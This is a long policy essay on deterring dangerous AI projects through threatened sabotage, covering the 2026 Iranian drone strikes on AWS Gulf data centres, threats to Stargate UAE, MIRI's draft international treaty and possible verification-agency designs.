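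The Iran case is better evidence of what happens when the threat fails. The red line for Iran was never entirely clear, since American officials moved between forbidding a weapon and forbidding all enrichment. Still, the situation had more of MAIM's stabilising features than a dispute over AI would have today. Iran had accepted inspectors, the two governments had mediators, and the pressure had risen by steps over fifteen years, from the Stuxnet worm to sanctions to bombing. Hendrycks and Khoja could fairly reply that these measures were weak or broken by 2025. But gradual escalation neither persuaded Iran to stop nor kept the conflict small once the bombing began. Nine months into the second war, according to CBS News, oil prices were still well over 30% above their earlier level.

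China could do the United States far more harm than Iran has done, which might make American leaders much more reluctant to attack a Chinese AI project than they were to attack Iran. Chinese leaders might be similarly reluctant to attack an American project. The strikes on Iran are therefore poor evidence that one great power would carry out a threat of sabotage against another.

The timing of the attacks also damaged assurance, because both campaigns interrupted negotiations. Israel attacked two days before American and Iranian officials were due to hold talks on 15 June 2025, and the war of 2026 began two days after the two sides met in Geneva. A government asked to halt an intelligence recursion while diplomats worked out the terms would have to consider that the halt might only give its rival time to choose targets.

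A company or government close to the proposed red line would have the same reason to hide its work from an AI agency that Iran had to hide its uranium. Even if it meant to stop short of the line, it would not want inspectors to know how much of its research runs without people.

Sabotaging the data centre might also come too late, as bombing the enrichment plants did. Most of the work has already been done by the time a model is trained, as it has with uranium enriched to 60%, and the owner can run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train. A model is also easier to protect, because its owner can keep copies anywhere. Iran has only one stock of uranium, so an inspector who found all of it would know that the search was over.

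Snapback, under which agreed penalties take effect unless the UN Security Council votes to stop them, might be the most useful part of the Iran case for an AI agreement. If the United States and China accepted a treaty with this rule, neither could veto penalties against itself. They would have to agree to it in advance, while each still expected to be the one making complaints. The Council's five permanent members gave up very little by accepting snapback in 2015, because Iran was not one of them. Russia and China have since refused to honour the procedure, even though the penalties fell on Iran and not on them.

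## The attacks on data centres in the Gulf in March 2026

Iran answered the American and Israeli attack of 28 February 2026 by firing missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March some of the drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The Uptime Institute, a data-centre standards body, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the very large cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The attack is the best evidence so far on the physical side of MAIM, meaning how easily an attacker can disable a data centre and for how long.

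### What hit the Amazon sites

Amazon's account changed over two days. In its first notice, quoted by 404 Media, the company reported only that "objects" had struck one site in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), causing sparks and fire, and that the fire department had shut off the power and the generators. On 2 March it blamed drones. Two of its buildings in the UAE had been "directly struck", and a drone strike nearby had damaged a third, in Bahrain, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. Amazon described structural damage, lost power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting.

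Other accounts differ on the weapons. An early 404 Media headline blamed missiles, and Iran was firing both ballistic missiles and drones at the Dubai area that day. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris from a downed drone. Amazon could inspect its own buildings, so its account is probably the most reliable.

Iran's purpose is also uncertain. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which runs most of Iran's missile and drone operations, said it had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS handled American military work there. AWS declined to comment, Tom's Hardware reports. The explanation fits the damage poorly, since the direct hits were in the UAE. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said the more sensitive government work stays in facilities inside the United States, though the strikes may have affected some contractors' data. *Iran struck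 AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the American military runs the unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS and did not disclose whether the attacks had affected its operations. Iran may therefore not have hit any military computing, even if that was its target.

### How long the outages lasted

AWS divides its network into regions. Each has at least three "availability zones", groups of data centres with their own power and cooling, all within 100 kilometres of one another. A region can lose one zone and keep running. In the UAE the drones disabled two of the three zones at once, and the extra traffic strained the third, according to Halverson's *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech's exposure*. The ride-hailing company Careem, two payments firms and several of the country's largest banks had disruptions. The effects stayed local, unlike those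 of some AWS software failures that have spread around the world, according to the AP report *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (WTOP News, 2026).

The AWS region in Bahrain at first lost only one zone. Drone activity disrupted the region again in late March, and a second zone failed in April, which took the whole region offline. According to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility* (2026), the Guard claimed an attack on an AWS building in Bahrain within days of warning American firms that they were targets, and Bahrain's interior ministry reported a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack.

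On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover any data its customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the company's next update on Bahrain is due in early 2027. Even if the Bahrain region reopened then, it would have been offline for about nine months.

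AWS began advising customers to move after the first strikes, and most had left its Bahrain region before it failed in April, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. They could move in about a month because AWS has room for them in other regions.

An AI developer could save a half-trained model in the same way, but would need another cluster of similar size to continue training. Few exist, and rival companies own most of them, so the developer could lose months of computing power in a physical strike.

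In his forecast for MAIM, Oscar Delaney counted Chinese sabotage as effective only if it delayed American AI by at least six months. A few drones put some of Amazon's Gulf sites out of action for more than six months. But a similar attack in peacetime would probably cause a shorter outage, because Amazon had little reason to rebuild quickly in a place that Iran was still attacking.

### How cheap the attack was

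Analysts commonly estimate that an Iranian one-way attack drone costs $20,000 to $50,000, about the price of one advanced AI chip. AWS protects its sites with guards, fences, cameras and alarms, which are meant for intruders. The UAE also had modern air defences, but the drones got through.

The attacks did not need to be accurate to cause outages. In Bahrain, a drone that missed the building still cut the zone's power, and in the UAE, the fire department contributed to the outage by cutting the electricity. This supports the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that large data centres are easy to disrupt.

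It is unclear how many drones Iran sent, so the episode doesn't show how reliable such attacks are. If Iran sent only three, AI companies have a serious problem, but if three got through out of a hundred, a site with better defences might be fairly safe. Repeated attacks were more effective in Bahrain, where the region kept running through the disruptions of March and went offline only in April, when it lost a second zone.

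### The threat to Stargate UAE

Around the end of March the Guard published a list of 18 companies that it considered legitimate targets. The list included Apple, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Boeing and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi.

On 3 April Iran threatened a specific AI site, Stargate UAE, a $30 billion data centre that OpenAI, G42, Oracle and others are building in Abu Dhabi. Ebrahim Zolfaghari, a Guard general and spokesman for an Iranian military headquarters, released a video with satellite images of the site. According to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026), Iran would attack the site if the United States attacked Iran's power plants. Tom's Hardware quotes Zolfaghari as promising the "complete and utter annihilation" of American and Israeli facilities.

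The site's location was not publicly known, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that it was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had also targeted (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). Hendrycks has argued that nobody could hide a giant data centre from satellites, and he seems to be right in this case.

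Zolfaghari's threat looks a little like MAIM, because it publicly named a target, a condition and a consequence. But the condition had nothing to do with AI. Iran threatened an AI data centre to protect its power plants, which is deterrence by punishment. Under MAIM, the AI project itself would provoke the attack.

It is hard to tell whether Iran's threat worked. The April ceasefire came within days, and Clancy and Naugle wrote in June that Iran had not carried out the threat. It may have deterred the United States from bombing the power plants, or the United States may have agreed to the ceasefire for other reasons.

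In July the fighting resumed and American aircraft struck Darkhovin, a nuclear power station that Iran is still building. The Guard announced that it had responded by destroying Amazon's data centre infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain*. Neither Amazon nor Bahrain had confirmed this when the claim appeared. Darkhovin is arguably a power plant of the kind that Zolfaghari had promised to avenge, yet Iran does not appear to have hit Stargate UAE. The Amazon region it claimed to have struck had been offline since April. Iran may have been holding the larger threat in reserve, or may have doubted that it could reach the site.

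### How the governments responded

The United States was already bombing Iran when the drones hit Amazon's data centres, so it didn't have to decide whether to go to war over them. It does not seem to have announced any retaliation specifically for those attacks, and when it resumed its strikes in July, it cited an attack on a commercial ship. The Gulf attacks therefore don't show whether an American president would go to war over a data centre destroyed in peacetime.

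The attacks provide equally little evidence about whether a government would attack to stop an AI project. Amazon's sites were serving banks and delivery apps, and nobody has claimed that they were training a frontier model. Iran has no frontier AI programme, so it had no comparable data centre to lose in return. It also had less to fear from escalation than China would, because the United States and Israel had already killed its Supreme Leader.

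The UAE has changed its plans more visibly than the United States. Stargate UAE is the first phase of a campus planned to reach five gigawatts on a single site of about 26 square kilometres. Emirati officials began to review the design soon after Iran's attacks started. In September, four unnamed sources told Reuters that the campus would now probably become a network of data centres across the country, though the first phase would stay where it is, with some added protection. Officials were considering air defences, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and backup power, and might put the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review.

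Hendrycks and colleagues ask states not to build these defences around AI projects. The UAE wants them because of Iran, but they would protect the campus from any other attacker too. China might have particular reason to care, since the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips. A war unrelated to superintelligence has therefore given one government a reason to make its largest AI site harder to sabotage.

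### Comparison with the largest training sites

Clancy, of the University of Maryland, and Naugle, of Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, treat data centres as targets in a competition between states. Their model is a diagram of causes and effects and does not simulate attacks. In their model, a country's strength in AI depends on its chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. The country can build these up, and a rival can try to degrade them with drones, cyberattacks, economic pressure or diplomacy. A rival could also use propaganda to stir up local opposition to data centres and to the power and water projects that supply them. MAIM's escalation ladder leaves out this quiet form of interference.

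The model has no red line. A rival that is losing an arms race degrades whatever it can reach, and may attack ordinary economic uses of AI as well as military ones. The model describes Iran's behaviour in the Gulf better than MAIM does. Deterrence also works less well under these conditions, because holding back from an intelligence recursion would not protect a country from attack.

Clancy and Naugle also estimate the needs of eleven large AI data centres, ten in the United States and one in China, using figures that Epoch AI collected. The table compares five of them with the planned site in Abu Dhabi. Chip numbers are in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

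| Site | Power (megawatts) | Chips (H100 equivalents) | Cost (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Omaha, Nebraska | 189 | 110,000 | 6 |
| xAI Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | 279 | 281,000 | 9 |
| Alibaba, Zhangbei, Hebei | 474 | 168,000 | 15 |
| Meta Prometheus, New Albany, Ohio | 614 | 476,000 | 20 |
| Anthropic and Amazon's Project Rainier, New Carlisle, Indiana | 751 | 472,000 | 24 |
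| Stargate UAE, when complete | 1,000 | not given | 30 |

The table's figures go out of date quickly. By September 2026 Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts, more than three times the number in the table. Amazon does not usually disclose how many data centres it runs, so nobody outside the company can say how the buildings that Iran hit would compare with the sites in the table. Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts, due in 2026, would match the smallest of the eleven sites. The full five-gigawatt campus would draw slightly more than the combined total for all eleven in the table's source.

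Cooling is probably as good a target as power. Equipment this dense needs liquid cooling, and Clancy and Naugle estimate that Project Rainier uses about 458,000 litres of water. They give no unit of time, but their method makes it an hourly figure, or about 11 million litres a day. The estimate is rough because they apply an industry average to the site's power use. They don't cover substations, backup generators or spare parts, which would largely determine how long a damaged site stayed shut.

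The eleven sites are in only nine places, with two each in Memphis and New Albany. The two in New Albany together draw more than 1,150 megawatts, and an attack on the local grid might stop both. It would also cut off power to residents, the danger that Hendrycks and colleagues hoped to avoid by having data centres built far from cities.

Distance protects the American sites much better than it protected the ones in the Gulf. Iran could reach Dubai and Bahrain across a narrow sea. China is thousands of kilometres from Indiana, so it could not use the same kind of drone unless it launched them from a ship or smuggled them in, as Ukraine did to attack Russian bombers in June 2025. The Chinese missiles that could reach Indiana are the type that carries nuclear warheads, and American commanders would have perhaps half an hour to guess whether the warheads were nuclear.

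The Chinese site is closer to American forces, which have bases in Japan and South Korea and could use aircraft or cruise missiles. But Zhangbei is north-west of Beijing, so an American strike there would probably have to get past the air defences around the capital. In its first minutes, the strike could look like an attack on the Chinese leadership.

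## A draft treaty that joins inspection to a right of sabotage

Under MAIM, Washington would need nobody's permission to attack a site like Zhangbei. Other writers want governments to sign an agreement first and use force only to uphold it. Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early and very blunt proposal of this kind in his 2023 *TIME* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He wanted governments to shut down every large cluster of AI chips, cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and lower the cap as training methods improve. Governments and armies would not be exempt.

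Yudkowsky proposed an airstrike if intelligence indicated that a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster. He described no procedure for checking the intelligence. He also wanted allied nuclear powers to be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* criticised him for asking readers to fear a hypothetical extinction more than the nuclear war his plan might cause. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* objected that the proposal went well beyond a treaty with strong enforcement, since it would expose countries to attack whether or not they had signed.

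### The "threat of sabotage" regime

In their May 2025 research agenda, Barnett and Scher of MIRI describe four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In one, the "threat of sabotage", countries keep their AI projects at a low level because each threatens to interfere with the others, much as in MAIM. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war on this path as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium. They rate both risks as low on the path they favour, an "Off Switch", which would give governments the technical and legal means to halt AI development everywhere once they decide to.

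The sabotage regime is stable only if rivals can notice a dangerous project and stop it before its owner finishes it. This depends on how well they can see and disable each other's projects, and on the breakout time. Barnett and Scher think governments can improve all of these. The Treaty on Open Skies improved visibility by letting countries fly reconnaissance aircraft over one another's territory. Countries could lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centres and chip factories, as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The ability to sabotage is harder to preserve, because states strengthen their defences and attackers may run out of methods.

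Even a stable regime of mutual threats would address only the fear of rivals. If the United States and China convinced each other that neither sought dominance, both might still rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons, and neither would have much cause to sabotage the other. Barnett and Scher therefore want governments to move from threats to an Off Switch agreement. Their team at MIRI published a draft agreement six months later.

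### What the draft limits

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted fifteen treaty articles that governments could adapt if they became alarmed enough to act. The aim is to keep anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely, which might take decades. An earlier version, linked to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gave most of the work of checking compliance to a strong central authority, while the November 2025 draft leaves much of it to American and Chinese intelligence services. Scher and colleagues republished the paper in conference proceedings in July 2026, two months after MIRI's *Summary* (2026) restated the articles in plain language.

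The main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Anyone may use up to 10²² without reporting it. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and may use only methods on an approved list. Anything above 10²⁴ is illegal, as is using more than 10²³ to train an existing model further. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the maximum.

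This is the early red line that Abecassis argued for in his criticism of MAIM, but it would not be enough for long by itself. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, so it also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Deciding which research is illegal would be much harder than counting operations, and the draft leaves that decision to a committee.

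The draft also requires that, within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips be in a declared site that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. In the LessWrong discussion of *New Report*, MIRI's announcement of the draft, one commenter suggested a threshold of about 64 chips, because a cluster of 16 would need almost 2,000 years to match the largest training runs. A co-author replied that the disagreement came mostly from the draft's much lower limit on training.

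Gathering the chips in declared sites also makes sabotage easier. The authors intend this, and write that a credible prospect of sabotage strengthens deterrence by denial. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, they don't ask states to build data centres far from cities, because they expect an attacker could shut one down without much harm to people nearby.

### Who watches and who decides

A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor training and collect reports from members. Above it would be an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. The council would act only when both agree, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. It is modeled on the IAEA's Board of Governors, but no single government can block a finding by that board.

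Any member of the agreement can raise a concern about another, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the council can decide that there was a violation and then order more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions".

Article XII sets out these protective actions, which include cyberattacks on AI development, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Any member may take them against any state or other actor, inside or outside the agreement, if there is "credible evidence" that the target is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the limits or is about to. The draft defines an unauthorised training run above the limit as an attempt to build superintelligence, so the attacker does not have to prove intent. Inspectors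 of Iran's nuclear work had no such rule. Under the same definition, unauthorised training of a model weaker than many already on sale could be legal grounds for an attack, though the attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate.

Force is supposed to be a last resort. Sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council normally come first, but a member can skip them in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", a phrase the draft does not define.

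The Security Council's only role in Article XII is to receive the appeal, and nobody has to wait for its answer. The draft relies instead on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack. The authors argue that threats from superintelligence are so large and so fast that self-defence may have to be pre-emptive. They cite Chapter VII of the Charter as a precedent for lawful military action, but under that chapter the Security Council decides whether to act. Members could promise not to complain about one another's strikes, but the Charter takes precedence over any other treaty they sign.

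### One violation, step by step

Suppose a member other than the United States or China hides 4,000 H100 chips in an undeclared building and starts to train a model. According to the paper, intelligence services can probably find sites with around 10,000 chips, but it is uncertain whether they can find sites with 1,000, so the first alert might well come from an engineer at the site. The treaty requires members to protect such informants and offer them asylum. Its technical body passes the engineer's report, unfiltered, to the United States and China.

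The United States then demands an explanation within five days. Under the paper's assumptions about chip speed, the site would pass 10²⁴ operations in about three days, but it would need about four years to match the 5 × 10²⁶ operations that the LessWrong commenter gave for the largest runs.

The United States can also request a challenge inspection, which the council must approve. The suspected state must then open the building within 24 hours, and foreign officials may search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. Both the accuser and the accused must accept the inspectors. If the inspectors find the chips, the council can declare a violation and order the state to surrender them. If the state refuses, members impose sanctions and perhaps appeal to the Security Council. If training continues, the United States might disable the cooling system with a cyberattack, then bomb the building if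 the owner repairs it.

At the start of the attack, or as soon as security permitted, the United States would have to publish what it was targeting, why, and what would make it stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The attack would end when the coalition certified that the work had stopped, when the state verifiably gave up the chips, or when the attacker decided that the threat had passed. The council would then review whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly aimed.

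The sequence is orderly, but Article XII requires only credible evidence, not a finding, and the draft names nobody to judge that evidence before an attack. The United States could call the case urgent and attack on the first day on the engineer's word. The drafters hope their short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling, but they concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its security.

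An open breach by a large site would leave much less time to respond. On the same assumptions, Project Rainier in Indiana could match the largest runs in about twelve days, and the five days allowed for an explanation would use up much of that. The authors accept that keeping the chips makes breakout faster, and say that destroying them and their supply chain might extend the time needed to a decade or more. They chose not to require this because people would lose access to existing AI, and they expect strong verification and political will to be enough.

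### When the suspect is China or the United States

If China hid the 4,000 chips, the five-day deadline would still apply, but China could refuse the inspection by withholding its vote. It could also block the finding, because the draft as it reads does not require a council member to step aside when it is accused. The United States could do the same, so each of the council's two members would have a veto like the one permanent members have on the UN Security Council.

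Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement on the grounds that it reflects who leads in AI. They think that neither country would join without such power and that a small council can act faster. The draft lets the council expand, but each new member would also have a veto.

The United States' remaining option would be to use force under Article XII, relying on its own evidence and bearing the risk itself. China's promise not to retaliate would offer little protection by then. This would resemble MAIM, but the United States would have better information, because its inspectors would already have been inside China's declared sites and a refusal to allow an inspection would itself be suspicious.

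In a later post, Abecassis presents the agreement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. The comparison works best when the threat is a third country, but here the two countries most able to build superintelligence would run the coalition.

### Countries that never sign

Members would normally refuse to sell advanced chips, or the machines to make them, to countries outside the agreement. This is meant to encourage those countries to join. A non-member that still built a large cluster would be open to protective action without the five days that members get to explain themselves, although the council could ask it for information.

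The reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to this in Yudkowsky's article. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a nuclear treaty with a similar provision would have invited its members to bomb those countries' reactors. The treaty's drafters answer that the world survived those countries' bombs but might not survive a single superintelligence, whoever built it. If they are right about the danger, the objection is much weaker, but governments that doubt it will see two great powers deciding which technology everyone else may have. A country outside the treaty would also have made no promise not to retaliate. If Russia stayed out, an attack on a Russian data centre would carry the same risk of nuclear war as it does without a treaty.

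Signing could also make a member easier to attack. Members must give the technical body the location, type and number of the chips in every large cluster and update this information every 90 days, and the body forwards everything to the United States and China. Iran has kept inspectors out partly because it fears that its enemies will use what they learn to choose targets, and the draft treaty explicitly provides for that use. American and Soviet negotiators exchanged the coordinates of their missiles under the START treaty, but each side had enough weapons to survive an attack and hit back. A smaller member would not have that protection, though it would have less to fear if it only wanted to run existing models.

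### The risk of pretext

A government could use a suspicious data centre as an excuse for a war it wanted for other reasons. The draft forbids members from using protective actions to take territory, overthrow a government, seize resources or pursue wider military aims. It also bans permanent occupation, but not temporary occupation. The killing of Iran's Supreme Leader in 2026 would have been hard to justify under these rules.

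The limits on using Article XII are hard to enforce. A member can complain that another has misused the article, but the complaint goes to the same council, where the United States or China could block a judgement against itself. The remaining check is publicity, since the attacker has to announce its conditions for stopping and other governments can compare its conduct with them.

Scher and colleagues answer that states will defend themselves against such threats whatever a treaty contains, and that similar agreements leave this unstated. They think writing it down makes the threat clearer and gives them a chance to limit it. These limits improve on MAIM, which does not require an attacker to explain itself. But the promise not to retaliate also makes an attack less risky. The promise covers only actions that meet the article's requirements, so a victim that thought the strike disproportionate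 would feel free to retaliate.

Under the draft, the coalition is supposed to verify that the threat has gone before an attack ends, but the attack could drive out the people needed to verify this. The authors' precedents include Stuxnet and two attacks that coincided with a loss of inspections. UN inspectors left Iraq just before Operation Desert Fox, the American and British bombing in December 1998 that followed disputes over inspections, and did not return until 2002. The strikes on Iran in June 2025 ended most inspections there.

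### Whether members would stay

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They propose reaching the agreement in stages, beginning with a joint promise by the United States and China not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals.

Some critics who also fear superintelligence doubt that such an agreement would last. On LessWrong, a supporter of a rival proposal called Plan A reported that his group had run several wargames of similar regimes, and that the regimes often broke down. He also objected that a ban on AI research would slow the work needed to make superintelligence safe. Plan A would let developers continue, under international control, up to the most capable systems that people can confidently control, and use those systems for safety research. Another commenter replied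 that researchers under the treaty could ask the governing body for more computing power when they needed it.

The draft tries to discourage states from leaving. A state that leaves must give twelve months' notice, remove or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips under supervision, and remain subject to protective action afterwards. The authors admit that this may not stop a determined state, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built bombs despite sanctions. They mention stronger measures left out of the main text, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, or new chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences.

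## How sabotage threats could work alongside a verification agency

MIRI's draft treaty provides for both inspection and sabotage, but lets a member attack based on its own reading of the evidence. An agency could have more say in that decision, or it could have none and only pass facts to governments, which would go on threatening each other as before. Governments might promise not to attack inspected sites, or to attack only after the agency had found a violation. Or governments and the agency might share control of a switch that turns a data centre off, so that nobody needs to attack it.

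### The plan of 1946

American officials worked on a similar problem in early 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, asked a panel of consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power company, led the panel, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of its ideas.

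The consultants thought inspection alone would fail. If governments ran their own uranium plants and inspectors only watched for the last step to a bomb, every government would suspect the others of preparing to take it. They proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants everywhere, leaving countries only the work the consultants considered safe, such as small research reactors. This would make inspection easier, because a government caught running its own enrichment plant would be in breach whatever it said the plant was for.

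Under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, the authority would also spread its plants among countries. A government could still send soldiers to seize the plants on its territory, but everyone would notice, and the other powers would not be far behind because they would have similar plants of their own. The plan specified no punishment for a seizure. It gave other governments time to respond and left the choice of response to them.

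Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Acheson and Lilienthal disliked the change because they thought that if a great power cheated, the others would be close to war whatever the voting rules were, and that the demand would give the Soviet Union a reason to refuse. The Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto and wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first, and the plan was never adopted.

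An AI version would put the largest clusters of chips in several countries under a joint operator. If a government expelled the operator, other countries would have a far clearer signal of its intentions than any spy's report on automated research. But they would have less time to respond than if it had seized uranium plants, which need time to produce enough material for a bomb. A government that seized a data centre could copy the models stored there within hours.

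Policy in 2026 also goes in the opposite direction. In November Trump told reporters that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The 1946 panel also relied on a distinction between safe and dangerous work that later proved less firm than it had hoped. That distinction is even weaker for AI chips.

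### What an inspection adds

A threat of sabotage works only as well as the evidence used to decide when to carry it out, and a verification agency helps most by improving that evidence.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is secretly breaking an agreed limit, and that an intelligence service raises an alarm for 80% of cheats but also for 10% of honest states. In 1,000 such cases, it would raise alarms about 40 of the 50 cheats and 95 of the 950 honest states. A government that attacked on the basis of an alarm alone would therefore attack an honest state in 95 of 135 cases, or about 70% of the time.

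Now suppose that independent inspectors visit all 135 suspects. They catch 90% of cheats and wrongly accuse 2% of honest states, so they accuse 36 cheats and about 2 honest states. An accused state therefore has about a 95% chance of being a cheat.

| Evidence | Chance that the rival is cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Intelligence alarm | 30% |
| Alarm, then inspectors report a violation | 95% |
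| Alarm, then inspectors find nothing | 4% |
| No alarm, and inspectors find nothing | 0.1% |

The last two rows, which matter as much as the 95%, show that a clean inspection after a false alarm brings suspicion back to slightly below where it started, and that regular clean inspections make it very small. Each government can then believe that the other is holding back, which is what makes restraint valuable in the earlier cost-benefit model. Shlomit Wagman (2026) makes the same point about a safety pact in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, arguing that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. She thinks shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide that confidence without trust.

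Waiting for inspectors would also let 14 of the 50 cheats escape instead of 10, because the inspectors would clear 4 of the 40 that the alarm had caught. But it would spare about 93 honest states an undeserved attack. Acting on the alarm alone therefore makes sense only to someone who thinks that missing a cheat is more than 23 times as bad as attacking an innocent country. A person who expects an unauthorised superintelligence to kill everyone may well think so, which helps to explain why MIRI's drafters did not make a finding compulsory.

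The inspectors' errors also have to be independent of the spies' errors. Spies might wrongly suspect an honest state because it runs an unusually large cluster for odd purposes, and the same cluster might then confuse the inspectors. If the inspectors wrongly accused 20% of the honest suspects instead of 2%, the chance that a reported violation was real would be only 65%. For AI, 2% is optimistic anyway. METR had Anthropic's cooperation when it examined the company, and much of what it saw still had several plausible interpretations.

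### If the agency only informs

The body that monitors nuclear testing already works this way. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, but its organisation runs more than 300 stations that monitor for explosions underground, in the oceans and in the air, and it detected all six North Korean tests. It sends the data to member governments, which under the treaty judge for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test.

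An AI agency on this pattern would report how many chips a site holds, how much power it draws and whether anyone has moved equipment since the last visit. There would be no vote for anyone to veto. Governments outside the dispute would get the same facts as the attacker, and an attacker that had ignored those facts would find it harder to win support.

The agency's findings would help a government that wanted to decide well, but no government would have to act on them. Israel bombed Osirak although inspectors had reported no violation. A government could attack when it was only 30% confident of a violation, without waiting for a visit, or quote the agency's reports selectively to justify an attack it already wanted. Of the possible arrangements, this one would require the least of Washington and Beijing, but it would also change their behaviour the least.

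### If inspected sites are off limits

India and Pakistan signed an agreement in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. Every January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of the installations it covers, and they kept doing so after they fought in May 2025. The agreement has no inspectors, and each country decides what to list.

An AI agreement could offer the same protection to data centres that accept inspection. This would restore some of the assurance that the attacks on Iraq and Iran undermined, since governments would gain something by allowing inspectors in. The threat of sabotage would still apply to hidden sites, which a legitimate project has no reason to use.

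A developer could exploit a site's protection from sabotage by running ordinary services in a data centre for a year and then turning the same chips over to automated research. So the protection would have to lapse when inspectors reported a violation or lost access. Switching the chips to other work might take only hours, so occasional visits would not be enough, and some form of permanent monitoring would have to run on site.

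Ending a site's protection from sabotage when inspectors lose access also has a drawback. Suppose the United States struck a hidden Chinese site and China responded by sending all inspectors home, as Iran did in 2025. Every inspected site in China would lose its protection just when both governments were most frightened. A grace period of a week or two would help, if the United States were willing to wait.

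### If sabotage needs a finding

Requiring a finding of a violation before any attack would prevent most of the 95 mistaken attacks in the example. It would also matter a great deal who makes the finding. If the United States and China could each block a ruling against itself, as MIRI's draft allows, neither could ever be lawfully attacked. The first time the rule prohibited an attack that one of them wanted to make, that country would probably ignore it.

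Trade law offers a way around this. Since 1995, a ruling by a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel has taken effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. If the loser neither complies nor settles, the winner may raise tariffs on it up to an approved level. Retaliation is therefore authorised after an independent finding, and the United States and China have both lost cases under this system. But the United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body until, in December 2019, it had too few judges to hear cases. A losing country can now block a ruling by appealing to a body that cannot hear the appeal. A great power that disliked an AI agency's rulings could disable the agency in the same way.

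A verification agency might also act too slowly. The IAEA's Board took more than three years to report Iran to the Security Council after the country's hidden plant came to light, and an intelligence recursion might finish sooner than that. A small standing panel of experts could rule within days, but its members would know that their votes might start a war. Some would want near certainty before accusing anyone, and a panel that required 99% certainty would rarely authorise anything in time. The accused would also see the ruling coming and could copy its models elsewhere while the panel deliberated.

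### If the parties share an off-switch

The off-switches that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest could be designed so that no government can shut down a rival's project alone or veto the shutdown of its own. For example, each advanced chip could need a new digital licence every month, signed by any two of the owner's government, the rival government and the agency. The owner's government could then keep its chips running with one other signature, but they would stop if the rival and the agency both refused to sign.

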